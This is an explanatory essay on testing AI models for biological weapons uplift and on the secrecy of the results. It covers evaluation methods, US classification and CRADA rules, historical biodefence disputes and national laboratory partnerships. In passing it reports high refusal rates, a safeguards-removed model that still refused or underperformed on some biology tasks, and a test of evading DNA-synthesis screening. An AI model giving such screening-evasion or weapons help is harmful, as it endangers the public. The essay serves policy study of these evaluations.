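# Public-private partnerships for testing AI models for biological risk, and the secrecy of their results

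## How AI models are tested for biological risk, and how a result becomes secret

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal of biology from the papers, textbooks and web pages in their training data. Researchers use them to search the literature, plan experiments and design proteins. The same knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon, so AI companies and governments test how much help new models would give. These tests are a type of dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. An evaluation done before the developer releases the model is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

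AI developers, government bodies, universities, nonprofit groups and national laboratories all test AI models for biological risk. National laboratories, such as Los Alamos, are research laboratories that the US Department of Energy owns or funds. No single organisation has everything a good test needs, which is why government and private organisations might work together. The main argument against such partnerships is the risk of leaks. A test may reveal a true fact that is dangerous to spread (an information hazard), and each extra participant could leak it. To prevent this, a government can classify the finding, which means marking it as secret so that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. But classification also hides the finding from most of the world's virologists and from the outside critics whose scrutiny was part of the reason for working together.

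### Uplift, and four ways of testing for it

Testers mainly want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. If 10% of people complete a task with the internet, and 20% complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of two. It matters which figure a tester reports, because going from 1% to 2% is also a factor of two, but it is an uplift of only 1 percentage point, and 98% of people still fail.

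Making a weapon takes many steps in a row, so a test result on one step is weak evidence, in either direction, of how much a model helps with the whole job. Suppose the job has five independent steps and a person has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of finishing is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. A model that raises the chance at every step to 70% raises the chance of finishing to about 17%, more than a fivefold gain. But if the person always fails at one step and the model doesn't help with it, the chance of finishing stays at zero however much the model helps with the other steps.

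The easiest test to run is a question set. Testers write questions with known answers, put them to the model and grade the replies, usually by machine, and they can rerun the set on every new version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the company's Claude models, reports that the model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.221. That score is good evidence that the model knows things many virologists don't, but much weaker evidence that a person would succeed in the laboratory with its advice, since a lot of laboratory skill is never written down as questions and answers.

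Refusals also distort these scores. SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds and runs biosecurity tests, gave a range of models question sets on pathology and molecular biology, and found that two of them, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. A model that refused 90% and got the rest right would score 10% if refusals counted as errors and 100% if the grader left them out. Neither score measures its ability, because the questions it agreed to answer may well be the easy ones.

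Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and rate the model's help, costs more. Anthropic's panel for Mythos 5.1 rated uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights that a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists put the model at about the level of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4.

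Red-teaming can find failures that nobody thought to write a question about. Anthropic's reviewers reported scaling errors of an order of magnitude, figures that proved to be guesses, and a habit of dismissing real obstacles until somebody objected. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others tended to carry them forward. I think this is the most useful finding, because it suggests that a score from experts could overstate what a novice would get. But a panel is small enough for one reviewer to change the result (as the chemists' ratings show), and it has no comparison group, so each expert has to imagine how the work would have gone without the model.

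Anthropic and Frontier Design Group ran a tabletop exercise that paired PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise could not test this because every team had the model. It compared specialists with generalists and did not measure uplift, which is how much the model improves people's performance.

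In an agent task, testers give the model tools, such as web search and software, and a long piece of work to finish alone. Such a task takes a lot of work to design but is easy to repeat, and it resembles the way people now use models more closely than a question set does. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. The results are hard to grade because the model produces a design on a computer that nobody builds. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio task on evading DNA-synthesis companies' screening, on which Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. The automatic grader may fail approaches that would work and pass designs that would not, so the company doubts that the score reveals much about real biology.

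Only an uplift trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how they do. The task may be a written plan or laboratory work, as in a 153-person trial discussed later under evaluators outside government. Trials are slow and need many participants, especially when success is rare. A trial needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the result would be unlikely to change its assessment.

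Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, pointed out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test the whole process of making a biological weapon, because that would mean letting a participant build one. Even large trials therefore use safer stand-ins, and someone has to judge how well the results apply to the real process.

### What a good test needs, and who has it

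A good test needs five things. The first is a safeguards-removed model, a version without its refusals and filters, which outside testers have to ask the developer for. Even this version can fall short, as Anthropic's did for Mythos 5.1 when it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. The test also needs biologists who can write hard questions and spot a plausible wrong answer, and people who know what real attackers have tried and where they got stuck, much of which is classified. It needs secure facilities for the model, the records and sometimes laboratory work. Finally, the testers need to be independent of the developer, because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a reassuring result.

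The table shows roughly who holds what. A third-party evaluator here is a tester that is neither the developer nor a government body.

| | Developers | National laboratories | Universities | Third-party evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards-removed model | Yes | If the developer grants access | If the developer grants access | If the developer grants access |
| Biological expertise | Some staff, plus hired panels | Yes | Yes, across the widest range | Yes, at specialist groups |
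| Knowledge of real threats | Mostly what they see of misuse on their own services | Yes, through cleared staff | Little | Little, unless staff hold clearances |
| Secure facilities | For models, rarely for classified work | Yes | Some biological containment, little classified space | Seldom |
| Independence from the developer | No | Yes, though not from government | Mostly, depending on funding | Partial, since the developer controls access |

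Developers and national laboratories seem like natural partners, since the laboratories can supply the threat knowledge and secure space that companies lack. It is less clear that their joint testing is independent, because both may want the partnership to go well, and few other people can check the results if they are secret.

### Developers' own testing

Developers test first, so their reports are the baseline that any partnership has to improve on. The reports turn on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set out in advance, at which a developer considers that a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons:

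- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

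On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic wrote of both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it applies the safeguards anyway: real-time conversation filters, checks on who gets an exemption, and protection against theft of the model. This caution is reasonable, and the exact answer matters less once the safeguards are in place. But because Anthropic applies the CB-1 label without being certain, the label does not measure how many people the model would enable.

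The CB-2 verdict for Opus 5.5 relies heavily on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that the two differed only modestly, and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that counted against Mythos 5.1 three weeks before, including few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Test scores alone don't settle the verdict, which is a judgement about a body of evidence. In July, for example, Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly beaten it on some, yet Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field.

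An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed from the public evidence that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but considered this depth of testing inadequate for stronger models. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because developers leave out the dangerous questions and the model's replies, for good reason, and Anthropic redacted parts of its wider *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That report also updates the threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic both sets and tests its own models against.

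Independent testing fills only part of the gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. METR is a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems, and its work on this model concerned AI research, not biology. METR (2026) disclosed that it was not paid for the evaluation, had 10 business days of access for capability testing, and drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. None of this makes METR's findings wrong, but because they concern AI research, they can't be used to confirm the verdict on biological weapons.

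### When a result can be classified

Anthropic decides for itself what to black out, while federal agencies follow formal rules set by the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Those rules were still in force in August 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, issued a notice on appeals under the order on 17 August (ISOO, 2026). ISOO's director also described the order as the source of the classification rules, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

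Under the order, information can become classified only if it meets four conditions:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it, or somebody else produced it for the government.
3. The information falls into one of the order's listed categories.
4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

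Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. To see the information, a person needs a clearance (a favourable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A cleared virologist at one laboratory therefore has no automatic right to read another laboratory's results.

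One of the listed categories is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, which easily covers a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This protects ordinary virology, but it probably does little to protect a weapons evaluation, whose whole purpose relates to national security. An official may also classify a compilation of unclassified items, even public facts, if combining them reveals something new that meets the conditions above. A well-made question set could easily do so.

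Most of the difference between companies and governments comes from the condition about ownership and control. Suppose a developer's staff run an agent task on a model with its safeguards removed, at the company's expense, and get an alarming score. Officials normally have no power to classify the score, because the government does not own or control it and nobody produced it for the government. The company can publish it, keep it private or take it to an agency. If an agency instead pays the same staff to run the same task on the same model under a contract, they produce the score for the government, and an official may classify it if it meets the other conditions. The staff might then need clearances to keep working with their own results.

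Whether a finding can become secret can therefore depend more on the contract than on the finding's content, and the parties may settle this before anyone runs the test. If a company volunteers its score to an agency, officials can classify their own analysis of it, but this does not by itself make the company's original record a government secret. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which US law treats as Restricted Data, secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

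Officials may not classify information to hide errors or avoid embarrassment, or when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. Members of the public can ask for a declassification review and eventually appeal to an interagency panel. This process is slow, so it helps historians more than biologists who want to check a test result before a model is released.

### Weaker kinds of secrecy

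Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. People need a lawful government purpose to see it but not a clearance, so it is far easier than classified information to share with a university biologist working on a federal project. Like classification, CUI does not normally cover a company's private test, because it applies only to information that the government holds or that others create or hold on its behalf.

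CUI also restricts access within government less than classification does. ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data* describes an order by President Trump that directs agency heads to give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified agency data, to combat waste and fraud. An agency that wants to keep a dangerous result within a small team may therefore have a reason to classify it, even when marking it CUI would let more scientists help.

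A developer can use a confidentiality agreement, without government involvement, to stop an evaluator from disclosing the test questions, the model's replies or the company's trade secrets. The agreement binds only the people who sign it, and the usual remedy for a leak is a lawsuit after the damage is done. Protecting pathogen details is easy to justify, but an agreement that also let the developer withhold an unfavourable conclusion would defeat the purpose of hiring an outside evaluator.

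### Questions, answers and verdicts

A test produces at least three things that can be sensitive, and they don't need the same treatment.

The questions can be dangerous because they show an attacker which steps experts consider difficult. Even harmless questions need protection, because if they get into a model's training data, the model can score well by having seen them before, which invalidates the test.

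The model's answers are usually the most hazardous part of a test. A correct and detailed answer from a model without safeguards may be exactly the help that the testers were worried about. A wrong answer can also become hazardous when an expert marks it and writes down what the model should have said. Graders need to see all this material, but hardly anyone else does.

The verdict is a statement such as "CB-1 reached, CB-2 not". It contains no biological method, and legislators, customers and other developers need it in order to act. It carries some risk, since it could show an attacker which model is worth breaking into. The risk grows with detail, and a pathogen's name reveals more than a count of 1 pathogen in 10. Testers can often release a sanitised finding, a version with the sensitive detail removed, to people without a clearance. Those readers have to trust whoever removed the detail,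 because they can't see the questions and answers that would let them check the verdict.

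## Two earlier disputes over secrecy in pathogen research

Well before anyone tested language models for biological risk, officials had to decide how much of a dangerous biological finding to release, and to whom. In 2001 reporters revealed that US agencies had been studying biological weapons in secret, and critics argued that the secrecy made defensive work look like a treaty violation. Ten years later two university groups tried to publish experiments that made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, and the government looked for a way to hold back part of the results.

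### The projects revealed in 2001

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, New York Times, 4 September 2001) described three largely secret projects that imitated steps a state or terrorist group might take towards a biological arsenal.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 to learn how well a small Soviet-designed bomb would spread germs. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy such bombs. Its spies could not obtain one, so the agency had a replica built, without a fuse and other working parts, and tested it with harmless substances.

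Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to test whether the anthrax vaccine given to American soldiers worked against a modified strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal. Russia had promised a sample but never sent one, so the agency planned to recreate the strain. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that the US government had not yet made the strain and that legal reviews were continuing, but that the Pentagon planned to go ahead.

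Bacchus was the project most like an AI evaluation. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction, built a small production plant at the Nevada Test Site from commercially available equipment and ran it with harmless microbes. According to AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001), its officials wanted to learn how difficult and costly such a plant would be to build and whether it gave off signs that outsiders could detect. GlobalSecurity's profile of the project, *Nevada Test Site*, puts the cost at roughly $1 million.

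Like an uplift trial, Bacchus used a safe stand-in for a weapon to find out what people could do with the resources available to them. But it had no comparison group, and was closer to the internet-only half of a trial, with Pentagon experts instead of novices. It could show that a skilled team needed no special supplies, but not how an unskilled team would do, so the Pentagon went beyond the evidence when it concluded that a terrorist could easily build such a plant.

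The biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker warned of a related problem in *Biological Threat Assessment*. He called it "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an adversary would approach a technical problem as the analyst would. AI companies run the same risk when they hire experts to play the attacker.

The public learned that the plant was cheap, but not whether the sensors had detected it. This choice of what to disclose is fairly easy to defend, because an attacker would gain more from knowing how to avoid detection than from knowing that the equipment was affordable.

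### The treaty objection to secret testing

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but allows defensive research. Under its first article, countries may keep germs of types and in quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article makes no such exception for weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use" germs for hostile purposes.

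Critics of Clear Vision argued that even a partial bomb therefore broke the treaty, whatever the CIA meant to do with it. If countries could build delivery devices for defence, one that wanted to cheat could build every part of a weapon and call it research. A State Department official argued much the same within the government. The CIA's lawyers answered that the purpose was defensive, and officials from several departments, in a review led by a White House lawyer, agreed with them while the project was under way. The treaty's wording partly supports the lawyers, since nobody designed the replica for hostile use. But when officials reopened the question after the tests, they could not agree.

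The dispute over Jefferson was about the treaty's rule on germs. Clarke said the treaty allowed small quantities for defensive study. Alexander Gorbovsky, a Russian munitions official, replied that developing a new anthrax strain would violate the ban, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) reported.

Secrecy made both arguments harder to settle. When a project's legality depends on its purpose, other countries need evidence of that purpose, and they can't get it if they don't know the project exists. The United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members exchange to build confidence. Tucker argued that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret. He feared that rivals would respond by expanding their own programmes, which might start as defensive and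 become offensive. A 2024 US instruction that classified AI tests must not be mistaken for offensive work reflects the same worry.

The government's main answer was that others had checked the work. Clarke cited legal reviews, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress, and said that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about American defences. But former senior officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the Nevada plant to the White House, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programmes. The CIA said it had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant congressional committees on its own work. If the officials were right, secrecy had weakened the internal checks meant to make up for the lack of public ones.

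When a reporter then asked whether the disclosure had done any harm, Clarke said she did not think the level of detail revealed had harmed the programme. This concession implied that the government could have acknowledged the projects' existence and purpose from the start. It did not cover test data or designs, which the newspaper had not printed.

James Leonard, who had led the delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal" and thought the government should have done it openly. Tucker proposed a narrower form of openness, in which the United States would declare every biodefence project, including classified ones, but withhold technical details that could help an attacker. An interagency board would check compliance with the treaty so that no agency judged its own work, and congressional intelligence committees would receive detailed reports. The public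 would get a sanitised finding, and people with clearances from outside the responsible agency would see the information behind it.

Tucker also doubted that secrecy would keep the results safe. He thought the greatest danger came from trusted insiders, not burglars, so bringing more researchers into threat assessment would add to the risk even if they all passed background checks.

### The H5N1 papers

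H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, a fatality rate of 59%, though mild cases may have gone uncounted. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to study which genetic changes might make the virus spread more easily. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people.

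Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. He sent his paper to the American journal Science, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal Nature. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts with Secret clearances, to review both papers.

All 23 board members voted for redaction, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its chair said, in remarks recorded in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, that the board did not intend to keep those details from people with a legitimate need for them. In December 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services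 passed the recommendation to the authors and journals and promised to set up a secure way to share the omitted details.

Neither the board nor the department could force the journals to comply. In 2005 the department had asked another journal not to publish a paper about an attack on the milk supply, but the journal published it anyway. This time the journals agreed to wait, but Science asked for a written plan for giving the details to every responsible scientist who requested them for their work.

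That condition made the scheme much harder to run. Somebody had to decide who counted as responsible, keep the list and stop recipients from passing the details on. The risk of a leak also grows with the length of the list, so a list long enough to satisfy the world's flu researchers might have done little to keep the details secret. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and about 63% with 100.

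Other countries also had a claim to the details, because a WHO agreement entitles countries that share flu samples to a share of the benefits of the research. A country might stop sending samples if it could not read the results. In February 2012, a WHO meeting of 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself and voted to publish revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Its reasons are not entirely clear. The board cited clarifications in the new manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and a classified security briefing. Ken Berns, one of its members, told Holtcamp that redaction had proved unworkable because there was no good international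 channel for the details and no agency would take on the job. Both explanations may be true, but outsiders could not weigh them because part of the case for publishing was secret.

Fouchier still needed a licence to send his revised paper to Science, because the Dutch government held that European export controls on sensitive technology covered the manuscript. He thought the exemption for basic research applied, but he requested a licence under protest and received one in April 2012. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

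### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results are ordinarily published and shared. The directive favours leaving these results unrestricted and makes classification the way to restrict them when national security requires it. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2006) described this as the government's policy five years before the flu dispute. Officials could still ask scientists to withhold information, as they did with the flu papers, but if a scientist or journal refused, officials could only classify the research or let it be published.

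Classification was a poor fit for the flu papers. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had co-written an influential report on research with both helpful and harmful uses, pointed out that the United States can classify only American research, and Fouchier had done his experiments in Rotterdam. Fouchier had also already described them at a conference. Even if classification had worked, it would have kept the list of genetic changes from foreign health agencies, which might have used it to watch for dangerous viruses in the wild.

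Because of export controls, a compulsory review meant to allow careful sharing could make it harder to share results with the foreign scientists who needed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that fundamental research is exempt from these controls only while researchers are free to publish. If an agency requires a national security review before publication, the exemption no longer applies, and the researchers may need a licence to send the results abroad, or even to share them with a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory.

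The government responded in March 2012 with a policy that let officials consider restricting results before those results existed. The NIH had not realised what the flu experiments had produced until the groups submitted their papers. The new policy required agencies to review projects on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and agree with the researchers on how to manage the risks. If that failed, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or withhold funding, which were nearly the same options as before. The NIH's first review covered 785 projects and singled out 10. The policy applied only to research that the government funded or conducted, and Epstein notes that its 2024 successor also left out privately funded research.

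Nature's editors, by contrast, said they would no longer consider publishing papers whose key details were removed or available only to selected readers.

### Which lessons apply to AI test results

A flu paper contains a method, which nobody can take back once it is public. A model's score reveals much less. Someone who reads that a model did well on virology questions still has to get access to it, get past its safeguards and carry out its advice. But an adversary can use published scores to choose a model. This may help novices most, because they can't tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one and so can't rank the models themselves.

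Developers also have remedies that journals lack, such as adding filters, restricting access or withdrawing a model, so an alarming score may need to stay secret only until they have acted. These remedies do not work once people can download the model and run it themselves, because nobody can recall the copies. A high score for such a model stays useful to attackers, but health agencies and DNA-synthesis companies also need the warning.

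Redacting an AI test should be easier than redacting a flu paper. The list of genetic changes in the flu papers created the danger but also provided much of the benefit, whereas most people who need an AI test's results need only the conclusion. Critics, however, need to know how the test worked. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that developers' methods and results were often so opaque that outsiders could not tell what the tests measured, and it cast doubt on whether information hazards fully explained this.

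A private AI test also avoids the main legal obstacle in the flu case. Directive 189 covers federally funded research, so a company that pays for its own evaluation can share the details with a few reviewers under a contract. But if a university runs an uplift trial on a federal grant, the directive may apply, and a compulsory security review could bring in export controls. Whoever funds the trial needs to settle who may see a dangerous result and who will look after it before the trial begins. Officials tried and failed to arrange this for the flu papers after journals already had the results.

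Classification has the same geographical limit for AI as for flu. American officials can classify their own agency's test of a model, but a foreign institute with access to the same model can run a similar test and publish the score.

The flu review also depended on who took part. Kathleen Vogel, who studied the episode, writes in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* that intelligence units responsible for biological threats could not see the manuscripts or the board's deliberations, and joined only after its first recommendation. The board interviewed Fouchier and Kawaoka but did not visit their laboratories or question at length the staff who did the work, so it could not judge how much unwritten skill the experiments took. An AI test that relies on written answers has the same limitation, and adding intelligence analysts would not fix it without people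 who know the laboratory work.

The treaty objection applies less strongly to most AI tests than it did to Clear Vision, because asking a model questions produces text, while the treaty's main prohibitions concern germs, toxins and the means of delivering them. The objection grows stronger if a government laboratory tests a model's designs by making them. Other countries would then have to take the purpose on trust, as they did in 2001, unless the government had told them that the programme existed and who outside the laboratory was checking it.

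## Two Department of Energy partnerships: biology with OpenAI, nuclear weapons with Anthropic

In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and also has a biology division, agreed to work with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to study how much an AI model helps people with laboratory work. Earlier that year the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, had begun testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build one. A contractor runs Los Alamos for the NNSA, so both projects fall under the same agency and make a fairly close comparison. The main difference is that US law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret unless officials release it, whereas information about biology is open unless officials classify it.

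### The Los Alamos laboratory study

OpenAI had already tested whether GPT-4, an earlier model, helped people with written tasks related to biological threats. It found a "mild uplift", according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). But OpenAI (2024) pointed out that someone who can describe each step of a technique such as mass spectrometry may still fail to carry it out with real samples. The new study would therefore put people in a laboratory with GPT-4o, which could also handle images and speech. A participant could point a camera at the equipment and ask what was wrong instead of describing the problem in writing.

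The partners chose harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones. OpenAI's examples were putting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells, and separating them in a centrifuge. Axios reported that in the first experiment, someone who might have little skill in molecular biology would engineer E. coli bacteria to produce insulin, as drug companies routinely do. The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved task completion and accuracy.

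Ordinary tasks have some practical advantages. Models rarely refuse to help with insulin, so the testers probably didn't need a model with its safeguards removed, and neither announcement mentioned one. A trial also needs fewer people when success is common. About 93 people in each group could detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%, compared with about 435 for a rise from 5% to 10%.

OpenAI said the study would include both experts and novices, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts, even though it cited the risk that models might help non-experts as a reason for the work. The difference matters because helping experts would let skilled people work faster or make fewer mistakes, whereas helping novices would increase the number of people who can do the work at all. In their announcements, neither partner said how many people would take part or what the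 comparison group would use instead of GPT-4o.

OpenAI contributed GPT-4o, along with a real-time voice system it had not yet released and its experience from earlier written tests. Los Alamos contributed laboratories, biologists and a new group that assesses AI risks. The laboratory also has staff who know about real threats, but the announced tasks did not obviously draw on that knowledge.

The harmless tasks should also have made the results easier to publish. Los Alamos works for the government, so an official could classify what it produced if the other conditions for classification applied, but it would be hard to argue that disclosing how many people managed to make insulin would damage national security. Information about how well each task stands in for a step in making a weapon is more sensitive. Someone with secret knowledge of which steps are difficult could provide it, but officials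 might classify it. Outsiders could then see the scores without knowing how relevant they are to making weapons.

### What has come out since

As of October 2026, neither partner appears to have published results or announced that the study was finished. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published seventeen months after the first announcement, describes the aims of the work but gives no scores or number of participants.

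The partners may have dropped the study, may still be working on it, or may have finished it and kept the results private. The lack of published results is only weak evidence of a worrying finding. A finding of no uplift would have been reassuring and fairly easy to publish, but developers replace their models quickly and may lose interest in a study of an old one. Other researchers have since published a 153-person laboratory trial with novices, which partly answers the question.

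The same OpenAI announcement describes the company's other work with the department. OpenAI has installed its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from all three NNSA laboratories share. More than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models, the most capable of their time, at an event across nine national laboratories. OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with the department to support the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google and xAI among the other partners. A department that relies on a company's models for its own science has more to lose from an alarming result about them, though none of this compromises a particular test.

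### Cooperative research agreements and the five-year rule

Los Alamos and OpenAI did not say what kind of contract they signed. National laboratories and companies often use a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created CRADAs in 1986, when it amended the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act to help companies use federal research, and extended them in 1989 to laboratories that contractors run. Both the laboratory and the company can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but only the company can contribute money.

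Under a CRADA, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that the company brings to the project, and this protection has no time limit. The laboratory can also agree to withhold new results for up to five years after the project produces them, but only results that would count as trade secrets or confidential business information if the company had supplied them. During that time, it can refuse requests for those results under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public ask for federal records.

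If a project produced protected results about a model in January 2025, the laboratory could withhold them for five years, until January 2030. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 about three weeks apart, so by then the results would probably describe a model that few people still used.

Commercial value is also a poor guide to danger. A developer could plausibly argue that an embarrassing score is confidential business information. But a list of novices' laboratory mistakes, with an expert's corrections, might help an attacker without being worth anything to a competitor. If so, the five-year rule would not cover it. The Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for dangerous but unclassified information, and marking a document as controlled unclassified information does not create one. To withhold the list, the laboratory would have to find another exemption or ask an official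 to classify it.

The Los Alamos study may fall under a CRADA, but laboratories also do work that companies pay for in full, under different terms. The 2025 memorandum does not show which arrangement applies, because it leaves the details of individual projects to later agreements.

### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. The agency then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. The tests took place in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) reported that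 an October 2024 national security memorandum put the NNSA in charge of the government's nuclear tests of AI models but gave the department only a coordinating role on biological threats.

The public knows which two models the NNSA tested, but Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

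### Restricted Data

Anthropic needed the government for this work because of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. Officials can remove data from this category, and they have removed most of what civilian power stations need. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so on a literal reading it covers a weapon design that a student works out alone from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

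Courts have barely tested how far this goes. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public material, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A district court granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no higher court ruled.

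A language model could do much the same as Morland. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that if a model gives instructions for building a nuclear weapon, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model only combined public sources. They also suggest that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, might be born secret if anyone can download them and extract the information. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the replies, perhaps only the replies would be secret.

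Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a developer would be liable. This seems too confident, because their main precedent is a single injunction that does not bind other courts. The Act's penalties also require an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. They answer that the judge in the Progressive case appeared to assume the second condition was met once the government had shown that the article could be harmful. They add that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could count against it. If they are right, developers have a legal reason to say less about the dangers of their models.

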